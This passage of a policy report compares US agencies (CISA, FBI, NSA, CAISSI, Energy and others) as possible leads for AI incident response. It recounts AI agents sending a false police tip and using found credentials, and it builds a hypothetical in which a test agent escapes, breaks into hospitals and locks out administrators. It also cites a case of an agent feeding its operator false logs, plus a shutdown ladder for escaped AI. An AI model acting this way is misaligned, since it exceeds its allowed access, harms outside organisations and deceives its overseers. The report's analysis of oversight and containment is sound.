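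The nine-day delay is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote that it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, and there is some value in confirming the facts before telling a police force that an AI system sent it a false tip. But the police could have looked up a tip with a known date and time almost at once, so Anthropic could have sent a short warning first and the details later. If either law covered an event this small, nine days would meet California's 15-day deadline for critical safety incidents but miss New York's 72-hour deadline.

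### One agency at a time

Each affected agency dealt with the companies largely on its own. OpenAI notified organisations as it found that they might have been affected. Anthropic notified each agency separately and also briefed the White House. Separate notices were a sensible way to reach the people who ran each website, but they gave no agency an obvious reason to ask what had happened to the others.

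Several groups therefore had only some of the information. OpenAI and Anthropic could each search their own records but not each other's. Transluce could look across developers, but only at traces that agents had left in public. The White House knew about Anthropic's cases from the company's briefing and presumably knew something about OpenAI's. It is unclear whether any official considered the two companies' cases together, and no agency appears to have published a combined list.

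Outsiders would find it hard to list the organisations involved because Anthropic did not name them, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's examples besides the police and visa cases include a model that used access codes it had found to reach the server behind a local government's property map, and another that queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Withholding the names was probably right, but it means that another county with a similar map could learn of the weakness only from Anthropic, the software's supplier or a government body that had seen the full list.

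CISA would be a natural agency to hold that list, because it already helps protect civilian federal networks. It may well have received one privately. But neither the SIF's statement nor the press accounts of the visa and police cases mention a role for CISA, so a state or county official reading them would have had no reason to call it.

### Good enough for small incidents

The improvised response was arguably adequate. The police tip misled no detective, the State Department processed no applications, and the Education Department found no damage. Anthropic judged that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. No agency appears to have ordered this, and a federal coordination group would probably have added little. Convening one for incidents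 this minor would also take time from staff who handle ransomware.

This argument's weakness is that it relies on how the incidents happened to turn out. The police did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the filter had let it through, a detective might have spent days on it, or contacted the victim's family, before Anthropic noticed anything. The model left no name or contact details, so the police would have had little chance of discovering on their own that no witness existed.

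The public learned of the Education Department and German wiki incidents from outsiders, which is part of the case that the events exposed a gap. Google also did not disclose that its Gemini model had guessed its way into three companies' websites in May until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who used to run the federal centre for AI testing, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce does that kind of work and would benefit from more demand for it, but his point is consistent with these incidents.

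Victims had the clearest grievance. Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that Anthropic must keep its models from affecting city systems "without the city's knowledge". The federal guidance published a week after Anthropic's report only partly addresses these complaints. Developers that follow it will be easier for outsiders to reach, but it is written for developers and doesn't give a police force or a hospital a federal contact of its own.

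The lack of a contact would not have mattered in Philadelphia, where the police did not know they had a problem until Anthropic called. It matters more when the victim notices first. An organisation that finds an intruder in its network can already call the FBI or CISA. But one that finds a run of strange form submissions may not suspect an AI agent, and if it does, it would have to guess which developer to ask.

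## Which agency could lead, and what speaks for and against each?

None of the obvious candidates has the legal powers, technical knowledge and staff to lead the federal response to every kind of AI incident. CISA comes closest when an incident spreads to other organisations' computers, although by mid-2026 it had about a third fewer staff than in January 2025. No agency looks well suited to lead the response to a control incident that stays inside a developer's network.

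### Six tests

A lead agency for AI incidents would need most of the following:

- **Legal authority:** existing law lets the agency act, particularly at a private company.
- **Technical knowledge:** its staff understand how frontier models behave and how developers test and contain them.
- **Staff on duty day and night:** somebody with the power to make decisions can answer a call at 3 a.m.
- **Ties to AI companies:** the developer's security staff already know whom to call, and trust them.
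- **Ties to states and infrastructure operators:** the agency can quickly reach hospitals, utilities and governors' offices.
- **Public acceptance:** people would tolerate the agency working inside a private company and perhaps reading its customers' data.

The tests should not count equally, because some gaps are easier to fill during an emergency than others. An agency can borrow model specialists for a week, but it can't borrow a legal power that Congress gave to another department or build trust with hundreds of hospitals overnight. A lack of technical knowledge therefore counts against a candidate less than it may first appear to.

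### CISA and Homeland Security

CISA already leads asset response under PPD-41 and takes reports at any hour. It can order civilian agencies to secure their systems, and it has a narrow subpoena power to identify the owners of vulnerable infrastructure systems so it can warn them. But it cannot order an AI developer to stop an agent or hand over its logs.

CISA's main problem is capacity. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. By mid-2025, nearly 1,000 people had left or been removed from active service, according to reports cited in an August 2026 letter to GAO about the cuts (Office of Representative Walkinshaw, 2026). In June 2026, MeriTalk put the latest reported total at 2,389, while CyberScoop quoted Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin as giving a figure of 2,200.

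Mullin told a House subcommittee on 25 June that he planned to recruit about 600 people over roughly a year, once the Senate had confirmed a new director. That would bring CISA to 2,800 people, which he considers enough but is still 15 percent below its size in January 2025. In September its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that about 250 recruits had tentative offers and were awaiting start dates, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. Andersen's first priority was to fill vacancies in the three divisions that a lead agency would depend on, which handle cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications.

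The administration's plans for CISA also conflict. Its budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, according to MeriTalk, and cut $700 million, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The proposal makes it hard for the department to recruit 600 people into the agency.

Funding was a more immediate problem in the spring. By April, a dispute in Congress had left DHS without a budget for about two months, and CISA could pay salaries but needed a legal exception for any other spending, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026). A serious AI incident would probably have qualified, since exceptions exist partly for emergencies, but officials would still have had to justify travel and contracts while running the response.

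CISA knows less about frontier models than its role would suggest. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Companies had the same complaint before PPD-41, which was meant to address it.

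CISA's greatest strength is still its ties to states and infrastructure operators, though the cuts have damaged them. State officials told CyberScoop that CISA's budget cuts had made their jobs harder, and The Record reported a similar complaint from Democrats in Congress about the agency's contacts with industry. CISA is now replacing its system of industry councils, one for each sector, with a framework that also allows regional and mixed groups. The new framework could suit AI incidents well, because a failed AI service might affect hospitals and banks at the same time. In September, CISA was still reviewing applications to join.

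The rest of Homeland Security adds little to what CISA offers. The Secretary has a general coordinating role under HSPD-5, but the department has no large group of AI specialists outside CISA. CISA was on its third acting director when Horizon surveyed the agencies in June, and an acting director may have less influence over cabinet departments than a confirmed one.

### The FBI and the Justice Department

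The FBI can compel a company to produce evidence, which CISA mostly cannot do. Agents can obtain search warrants, and prosecutors can issue grand jury subpoenas. The FBI also runs a 24-hour cyber watch centre and has field offices across the country. There is little reason to give any other agency the investigation of an AI-assisted attack or the theft of a model.

Those powers generally depend on a suspected crime or a threat to national security. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital supplier, the FBI can open an investigation because a person may have been behind the intrusion. But federal law on computer break-ins usually requires intent, so the FBI would have weaker grounds for demanding more evidence once it became clear that nobody had directed the agent, even though the response might continue for weeks.

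A developer may also hesitate to call the FBI, which could later recommend prosecuting it. CISA has no such power, so it is easier for a company to call when its own agent caused the harm. The FBI is also not responsible for restoring services. Horizon describes it only briefly, as the agency that investigates cyber intrusions and enforces computer-crime law, and no prominent proposal appears to make it the overall lead for AI.

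### The NSA and the Department of War

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, is probably the strongest candidate on technical knowledge. Horizon credits it with one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent, and its AI security centre has worked with CAISSI to evaluate models. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands the military's cyber forces and oversees the security of classified and military networks.

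President Trump's June memorandum could also give the NSA useful contacts at AI companies. Horizon says possible projects include joint exercises in attacking AI systems and help with vetting staff.

The law limits what NSA staff could do at a developer's offices. The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Surveillance law usually requires the NSA to get a court order before it targets the communications of someone in the United States. The NSA could still lend experts to the FBI or CISA, and it has supported both in earlier cyber incidents. But these limits make it a poor choice to lead a response at a private US company. An AI developer's logs contain many Americans' conversations, so an intelligence agency that read them would face political trouble even if the company handed them over voluntarily.

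The NSA's new role in testing has already drawn objections. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out that Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director overlapping authority to set the standards and to decide which models meet them. This concern would be stronger in an emergency, when the NSA might have to judge whether its own earlier assessment of a model had missed something.

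Secrecy is a more practical problem for the NSA, because much of what it knows is classified and few hospital administrators have clearances. The NSA has largely avoided deep cuts like those at CISA, though the Brennan Center says a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could weaken its ability to coordinate.

### CAISSI and the Commerce Department

CAISSI knows the AI developers best. It is their main government contact for testing and joint research, and it leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The word "unclassified" suggests that other agencies would handle the most sensitive tests. NIST's list of the centre's duties does not include emergency work.

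NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes CAISSI as a research unit and "a startup within government". A developer's staff might well call CAISSI first, because they already know its researchers. But there is no public sign that it keeps anyone on duty overnight, and its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it could not require access to a model after an incident.

CAISI is also small. Congress allocated it $10 million for fiscal year 2026. In November 2025, CNAS recommended that CAISI become the government's lead for AI risks and estimated that it would need $59.2 million a year, about six times its 2026 allocation.

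Its political position was shaky for much of 2026:

- The centre had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements shortly after it went up, while the White House was working out its June order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*.
- In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that somebody had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test results.
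- Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

NIST, the centre's parent agency, seems to have regained some influence since then, given its part in the October guidance. It would still be risky to build an emergency plan around the centre, whose future seemed uncertain only months earlier.

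The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of Commerce, has shown it can act quickly. On 12 June the bureau, which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' restrictions. At the time, the government's new process for testing models did not yet exist.

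The order shows that Commerce can restrict a model without waiting for Congress. It gives less confidence that Commerce would decide well, since the bureau seems to have relied on another company's tip and gave only vague reasons. Export controls would also be poorly suited to most domestic incidents.

### ODNI and its director

The case for ODNI rests mostly on Jay Clayton, who chairs the SIF and is acting National Cyber Director. He was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor in New York, so he knows finance and regulation better than most intelligence chiefs. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the appointment put him in charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. ODNI does not normally do that kind of work.

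President Trump said the task force would also have a broad range of contacts, reaching out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). An official who talks regularly to all of them could be a good spokesman in a crisis. But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan pointed out on the day of the announcement (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

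Without Clayton, ODNI is among the weaker candidates. It coordinates intelligence agencies but does not investigate crimes, repair networks or regulate companies, and the cuts it announced in 2025 weaken its case further. Naming ODNI in a permanent plan because its current director has influence would repeat a mistake from Hurricane Katrina. The role of principal federal official worked under one man then, mainly because of the other job he held.

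Clayton's acting post does not add much capacity either. The Office of the National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff, according to Horizon. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, argued that the office did not seem to be using its expertise to coordinate the executive branch's response to emerging cyber risks.

### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department is a stronger candidate than its small part in recent AI orders suggests. It has 17 national laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Its laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. Three of the laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, and their scientists also know a great deal about chemical and biological threats. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, mentioned the department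 as one place that could evaluate whether AI helps people make such weapons.

Energy also has the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which draws on scientists and engineers who have ordinary laboratory jobs and deploy when a nuclear threat appears. They usually support the FBI or another lead agency with knowledge it lacks. An AI team could work similarly, with specialists who already have clearances joining whichever agency was in charge.

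Rosen and O'Brien recommend something close to this in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. They want a reserve of pre-cleared experts, because normal hiring and security clearance take too long in a crisis. The June memorandum tells the government's personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts, which could become that group. Its members would also need to practise together and have equipment ready, as nuclear teams do.

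Christopher Covino, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, thinks the Department of Energy's laboratories are well placed to test AI systems with infrastructure operators because they have the expertise, test facilities and relationships. That is good evidence for giving the department a supporting role. Its relationships are strongest in energy, where it led the response to the Colonial Pipeline attack. It has much less to offer a hospital chain or a city police force, and it has no general power over AI developers.

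### The Treasury

Treasury quickly became important in AI policy, largely because Scott Bessent took a personal interest. It leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws, and it already has an office that shares threat information with banks and coordinates the response to incidents in the financial sector. If an AI agent made thousands of unauthorised payments, that office would know which banks to call and which regulators could help.

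The case for Treasury is weak outside finance. The Brennan Center argues that Treasury knows the threats to banking but lacks the expertise to head a government-wide approach to AI. This argument seems to apply to emergencies too. Treasury has no network of advisers who work with rural hospitals or water utilities, and Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would lead its AI work or how many staff they have.

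Supporters could reply that Treasury has influence with companies and the president, which CISA currently lacks. Treasury can use that influence to settle disputes between departments quickly, but may lose it when Bessent leaves office.

### FEMA

FEMA has run more large emergencies than any other candidate. It has a national coordination centre, regional offices and long-standing relationships with state emergency managers. A Stafford Act declaration also gives it money and some authority over other agencies. These strengths would matter if an AI incident left a region without electricity or drinking water for days.

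FEMA has little expertise in AI or in investigating computer systems, and no close ties to AI developers. Its experience in the pandemic suggests that it is risky to hand it an unfamiliar emergency at short notice. It is also short of incident managers and now takes a narrower view of its mission. FEMA could sensibly manage the physical consequences of an AI incident while another agency dealt with the model.

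### Who has argued for which agency

Many proposals cover which agency should test or regulate AI, but far fewer cover which should take charge in an emergency. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a law defining an AI incident or specifying who should investigate one, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

CAISI has the most public supporters, but even the strongest of them do not clearly propose that it run an emergency response. CNAS comes closest to naming a leader, since it would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across government. However, it mainly has in mind testing models, gathering expertise and advising other departments. CNAS would have CISA run emergency exercises, drawing on the expertise of CAISI and AI companies. It also wants a separate working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White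 House science office and the National Security Council.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House in June to let CAISSI keep testing models alongside the NSA and publish the results where possible. OpenAI's preference for a civilian evaluator also concerns testing. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer in the Obama administration who now works for the security company HackerOne, told Axios that the centre's absence from the June order was "hard to ignore". She was asking about its role in AI safety generally and did not propose that it lead the response to an emergency.

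Supporters of the Energy Department also point to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an Energy Department programme of mandatory evaluations for advanced AI. If the bill became law, the department would know more about new models before an incident, but that would not by itself put it in charge of the response.

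On 16 October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Officials might use that power during an emergency, but it is a regulatory power, and someone would still have to coordinate help for the victims.

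The Brennan Center wants Congress to set out clear lines of leadership and accountability, and says only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. It does not pick an existing agency, and its criticism of CISA, the NSA and Treasury suggests it would not be happy with any of them as they are now.

Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, make proposals closer to what an emergency requires. They work at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to critical infrastructure. They want developers to report serious incidents rapidly and preserve the evidence, and designated authorities to be able to order a temporary suspension when a developer cannot control the risks. But they argue that choosing between a White House AI chief, a new task force and existing agencies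 matters less than giving somebody clear objectives, powers and responsibility.

The choice of lead agency matters because existing agencies start with very different powers, although the title alone achieves little. Congress could change the law to let CISA suspend a model, but giving the NSA the same job would also mean rethinking long-standing limits on domestic intelligence work.

Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported on 5 October that CISA was absent from the SIF's announcement. President Trump evidently preferred officials he trusted over the agency with the most experience helping victims. That may be a reasonable way to choose people to coordinate policy, but it leaves the SIF without an obvious team to send to a victim such as a hospital.

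### Candidates against the tests

The ratings in this table are rough judgements of how things stood in early December 2026.

| Candidate | Legal authority | Knowledge of frontier models | Staff day and night | Ties to AI companies | Ties to states and operators | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and Homeland Security | Good for helping victims; weak over developers | Limited | Yes, but short of people | Fair | Strong, though damaged | Fairly good |
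| FBI and Justice | Strong when a crime is likely | Limited | Yes | Fair; companies may fear prosecution | Good | Fair |
| NSA and the Department of War | Weak at home, strong on military networks | Strong | Yes | Good | Limited | Poor |
| CAISSI and Commerce | Voluntary testing, plus export controls | Strong | No public sign of any | Strong | Weak | Fairly good |
| ODNI | Weak outside intelligence | Limited | Unclear since the 2025 cuts | Mostly through Clayton | Weak | Poor |
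| Energy and its laboratories | Strong only for energy and nuclear matters | Good | Yes, for nuclear emergencies | Fairly good | Strong in energy | Fair |
| Treasury | Strong only in finance | Limited | Unclear | Recent | Strong with banks | Fair |
| FEMA | Strong after a presidential declaration | Very limited | Yes | Weak | Strong with states | Good |

Which weakness is disqualifying depends on the incident:

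- **An attack using AI:** The limits on domestic work rule out the NSA as lead, despite its skill. CAISSI has no duty staff and no powers over the attackers. The FBI and CISA remain the best choices for their existing jobs.
- **A stolen model:** CISA cannot pursue the thief, which rules it out for the investigation. The FBI can, but it would need the NSA, CAISSI or Energy's laboratories to work out what the stolen copy can do.
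- **Help with a biological weapon:** A lack of authority over public health rules out every candidate for the medical response, which belongs to HHS. The FBI could still lead the criminal investigation.
- **A failed AI service:** The FBI has little to do if nobody committed a crime, and Treasury's authority is too narrow if hospitals are affected as well as banks. CISA is the best of the available choices, with FEMA managing any widespread physical harm.
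- **An agent that reaches other organisations:** The FBI's need for a suspected crime makes it unreliable as the lead once investigators rule out an attacker. CISA can keep helping the victims, although it would have to borrow people who understand the model.

If the agent never leaves the developer's network, every candidate agency lacks the legal authority it would need. CISA has no outside victim to help and cannot enter the company uninvited. The FBI may have no crime to investigate, and CAISI can examine the model only if the developer agrees. Extra staff, borrowed experts, or a president naming one of these agencies as the lead would not solve that problem. Congress would have to give one of them the power to inspect the model and, if necessary, keep it switched off.

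## One lead agency, several, or a White House coordinator?

No existing agency suits every kind of AI incident, so a plan would have to divide the work between agencies or give one official new powers. Emergency planners have used four main designs. PPD-41 assigns lead agencies by function, while the federal nuclear plan assigns them mostly by who owns or licenses the material. The national oil spill plan puts one official in charge at the scene, and President Obama appointed a White House coordinator for Ebola in 2014. Under present law, a combination of the PPD-41 and nuclear designs would probably suit AI best. The oil spill design would give the government more control over a developer, but only if Congress passed a law supporting it.

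An invented case helps to compare the designs. Late one evening, a developer is testing an agent in a rented data centre in Virginia. Without being told to, the agent leaves the test environment and breaks into a network shared by nine hospitals in Ohio. It changes the administrators' passwords to keep its access, and by 2 a.m. doctors cannot open laboratory results. The hospitals call the FBI because they think criminals have attacked them. The developer doesn't notice until 7 a.m.

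### Leads by function

PPD-41's division of roles would probably work well for the first few hours, when none of the agencies would need to know that the intruder was an AI agent. The FBI would look for the intruder, CISA would help the hospitals regain control of their systems, ODNI would check for links to foreign hackers, and HHS would find out which emergency rooms were turning patients away.

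The design works less well once the developer calls. The FBI might want the agent to keep running for an hour so investigators can see which other networks it has entered, while CISA might want the developer to stop it immediately. Neither agency can overrule the other, so the dispute would go to the White House unless the developer stopped the agent first.

If the developer refused to shut down the AI agent, PPD-41 would not give anyone the power to order it. Federal prosecutors could go to court, as they did in April 2021, when a judge let the FBI delete web shells from hundreds of hacked Exchange servers without the owners' prior consent. But that warrant was based on a crime by human hackers, and a judge might hesitate to grant one if nobody had directed the agent.

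Once investigators rule out a human attacker, much of the FBI's work ends. PPD-41 assigns no agency to find out why the agent left its test environment or to decide when the developer may run it again.

### Leads by owner or licence

The nuclear design grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. On the third day, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) officials recommended an evacuation after misunderstanding a radiation reading, and the state's experts disagreed. President Carter then sent a senior NRC official, Harold Denton, who became the main source of advice for the governor and news for the press. That December Carter made FEMA responsible for emergency planning outside nuclear plants, and in 1980 Congress ordered a national plan for reactor accidents. FEMA published the Federal Radiological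 Emergency Response Plan in 1985.

The current successor to that plan is FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023). Under the annex, the agency that owns, authorises or regulates the facility or activity generally leads, provided it also has authority to manage federal actions at the site. The NRC leads for a power plant it licenses, the Defense Department for a weapon in its custody, and NASA for radioactive material on its spacecraft. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads in most other cases, including those at facilities whose owners cannot pay or respond.

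An incident may have more than one lead agency. If an accident at a licensed plant affects people off site, FEMA may coordinate the federal response there while the NRC keeps its authority on site. An earlier plan, the *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the NRP*, also gave the main federal role to the agency responsible for the facility, but put DHS in charge of overall coordination in the most serious cases. No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since 1979, so a real emergency has never fully tested this arrangement.

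An AI version could make the Defense Department the lead for models on its own networks, and Commerce, through CAISSI, the lead for models that private companies develop. CISA, in a role like EPA's, could cover everything else. In the hospital case, Commerce would deal with the developer and CISA with the hospitals. Responsibility would pass between them at the edge of the developer's network, much as it passes between the NRC and FEMA at the plant fence. At 7 a.m. officials could locate that edge much more easily than they could explain the agent's behaviour, which is the design's main advantage over any plan that depends on knowing the cause.

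Its main weakness for AI is that developers are not licensed. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down because the operator needs a licence to run it. Commerce would have at most a voluntary testing agreement with the developer, so a shutdown would still require the developer's consent or a court order.

It can also be harder to say who owns an AI agent than who owns a reactor. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and sends the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Under a rule based on ownership, the developer, the firm or the data centre could count as the owner. Officials might also struggle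 to find the machines because, according to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

FEMA's annex has a useful rule for incidents of uncertain cause. Officials treat any possible terrorist incident as a real one until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI director, decides otherwise. A similar presumption for AI would bring in the FBI from the start. But the annex also makes DHS and FEMA the lead for all intentional incidents. An AI plan should probably not copy that, because the lead would change mid-response if investigators found that the agent had been obeying an attacker's hidden commands.

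### One official who can give orders

Three environmental statutes support the national oil spill plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills*. The Coast Guard leads on the coast and EPA leads inland. The lead agency supplies an on-scene coordinator, whom it chooses before any spill. States and the company responsible for the spill help run the response, but the coordinator has the final say when they disagree. If a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the entire response, and the company bears the cost.

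This design's hardest test began on 20 April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's well leaked until 15 July. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper based partly on confidential interviews, describes a response in which much of the public was unsure who was in charge, even though the law was fairly clear.

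Officials at the scene told the commission's staff that the government had been in charge from the start, but people had some reason to doubt it. BP controlled the underwater robots and all ship traffic near the well, and some Coast Guard members reported to BP employees. Some Coast Guard responders admitted they had mostly watched BP's first attempts to stop the leak. The Coast Guard knew how to collect oil from the surface but had little expertise in closing a well 5,000 feet down.

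BP also had a financial interest in what the government knew, because its penalties depended on how much oil escaped. Its early estimate of 1,000 barrels a day stood until 28 April, when government scientists raised the figure to 5,000. The final official estimate was more than 50,000. The Coast Guard declared a "spill of national significance" on 29 April, and Admiral Thad Allen, who had taken over in New Orleans after Katrina, became national commander. The commission's staff thought he might have been appointed sooner if the early estimate had been better.

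Senior politicians then worked around the plan. EPA's administrator took over decisions on chemical dispersants from the regional team responsible for them. The Energy Secretary's scientists gained a veto over BP's work on the well, although the plan gave their department no role. All five Gulf governors made themselves their states' coordinators, and in Louisiana this slowed decisions because only the governor could speak for the state.

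Congress would need to create a similar post for AI, perhaps at CISA. In the hospital case, the coordinator could order the developer at 7 a.m. to stop the agent and preserve its logs, and could settle the disagreement between CISA and the FBI in minutes. The coordinator would hand over to a national commander if the agent spread to other regions or industries.

The Deepwater Horizon response suggests that the coordinator would have less control in practice. The developer would hold the logs, much as BP controlled access to the well, and it might benefit from a low count of the systems its agent had entered. The coordinator would need independent specialists to read the logs, perhaps from CAISI or the Energy Department's laboratories. The public might also object to the developer's engineers being in the command post, even though the response would be very hard to run without them.

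### A White House coordinator

Doctors in Dallas diagnosed Ebola in a traveller from Liberia on 30 September 2014, and two of his nurses then caught it. On 17 October President Obama chose Ron Klain, a lawyer and former chief of staff to Vice President Biden, to coordinate the response. Klain had no medical background and no new legal powers, but he had access to people who had both. A meeting list from the American Presidency Project includes him, the homeland security adviser and the director of the CDC.

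It is hard to tell how much difference Klain made. Nobody else caught Ebola in the United States after his appointment, but hospitals were improving their precautions at the same time. In The Daily Signal, a former White House official who had worked on the Katrina review called him ineffective and complained that the administration had closed its White House effort without acknowledging any shortcomings.

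That complaint was at least partly unfair. Christopher Kirchhoff, who wrote the National Security Council's Ebola review, says in Al Majalla that it began in February 2015, involved 26 departments and agencies, and produced 21 findings and recommendations. But he later said that the country "didn't follow through" on preparing for the next epidemic, according to The Week's *Former White House aide who wrote report on Ebola outbreak*. Klain had left after about four months, and a temporary coordinator can do little about what happens to the recommendations after leaving.

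The Super Intelligence Force (SIF) is the nearest equivalent for AI. It reports to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune, so it should have similar access. However, Trump had not specified its powers by the day after his announcement, when The News International published *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its members also run other organisations, whereas Klain worked only on the Ebola response.

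In the hospital case, the SIF's chair, Jay Clayton, could perhaps have the FBI, CISA, HHS and the developer's chief executive on one call by 8 a.m. He could take their disagreements directly to the president. He could not lawfully order a shutdown, but he could ask the Justice Department to seek a court order. A developer with large federal contracts would probably cooperate before a court issued one. Agencies would have to brief him after six hours of work without him, and someone would have to take over the unfinished tasks when he moved on.

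| Design | Who decides | Who may order a shutdown, and under what law | Main handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| By function (PPD-41) | Each lead for its own job; the White House settles disputes | A court, most plausibly if prosecutors suspect a crime | When investigators rule out a human attacker |
| By owner or licence (nuclear plan) | Commerce at the developer; CISA at the hospitals | Commerce, if Congress created a licence; otherwise a court | At the edge of the developer's network |
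| One official (oil spill plan) | The coordinator | The coordinator, under a new statute | When a national commander takes over |
| White House coordinator (Ebola) | The coordinator by persuasion; the president if that fails | No new power; the coordinator can ask Justice to go to court | When the coordinator arrives and leaves |

### Stopping the agent

An official with the power to order a shutdown would still need somebody to carry it out. Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six steps against an AI system that has escaped control:

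1. The developer or the firm using the system detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider cuts its network access and cancels its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building's machines.
5. Officials make network companies disconnect the site.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity.

The third step would be enough in the hospital case if the agent were running only on machines the developer controlled. If the agent had copied itself to a server elsewhere, the lead would have to find and persuade that server's operator. Colgan and colleagues think going to court is the realistic option when companies refuse to act. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to a data centre, and that doing so might not work anyway. In two recent events, backup power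 kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Some members of Congress want a faster route. After the Hugging Face break-in, Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, would make the largest AI companies build a shutdown switch and let DHS order them to use it. The power would apply only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

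*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it is still dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who decides and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Both objections seem right, and a plan that named a lead would settle only who would use the switches.

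### What a designation must contain

Whichever design officials choose, the text will be of little use in an emergency unless it specifies a trigger, a severity scale, a rule for incidents of more than one kind, a deputy, a contact point, an exercise schedule and an end point.

A duty officer should be able to check whether the trigger has been met without knowing what caused the incident. One possible trigger is that an AI agent has entered a system its operator does not control, and either an essential service is failing or the operator cannot show that it has stopped the agent. A second could cover an agent that stays inside the developer's network but that the developer cannot stop. After Deepwater Horizon, neither trigger should depend on the company's own estimate of the damage. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises recent state and federal shutdown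 proposals for leaving the trigger undefined.

A severity scale for AI has to measure control as well as harm, which PPD-41's scale does not. Gruetzemacher's three classes of severity are meant for catastrophes, so most incidents would need something more modest, such as this:

| Harm outside the developer | The developer has stopped the agent | The developer cannot stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
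| None or minor | The developer reports; no federal lead | The lead agency sends specialists and prepares to go to court |
| An essential service fails in one area | CISA and the sector's agency help the victims | All leads meet within hours; Justice seeks a court order |
| Services fail in several regions or industries | Full federal coordination | The president decides on wider network or power cuts, as far as the law allows |

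Incidents that fit more than one category need a rule that keeps responders working while the category is uncertain. The FBI could join every serious case until it rules out an attacker, as in the nuclear plan, without becoming the lead agency for all of them. If a different agency should take over, one official should transfer the lead in writing, at a set time, after the new team has arrived.

The lead needs a deputy with the same authority, and the plan should identify both by post rather than by name. Four officers served in turn as federal on-scene coordinator for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. An AI incident would usually be shorter, but CISA has been without a permanent director for much of 2026.

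The contact point should be a single phone number that developers and victims can call at any hour. Callers will still sometimes choose the wrong agency. FEMA's annex requires a federal agency that receives a state's request by mistake to notify the correct lead agency, and the same rule could apply to a hospital's call.

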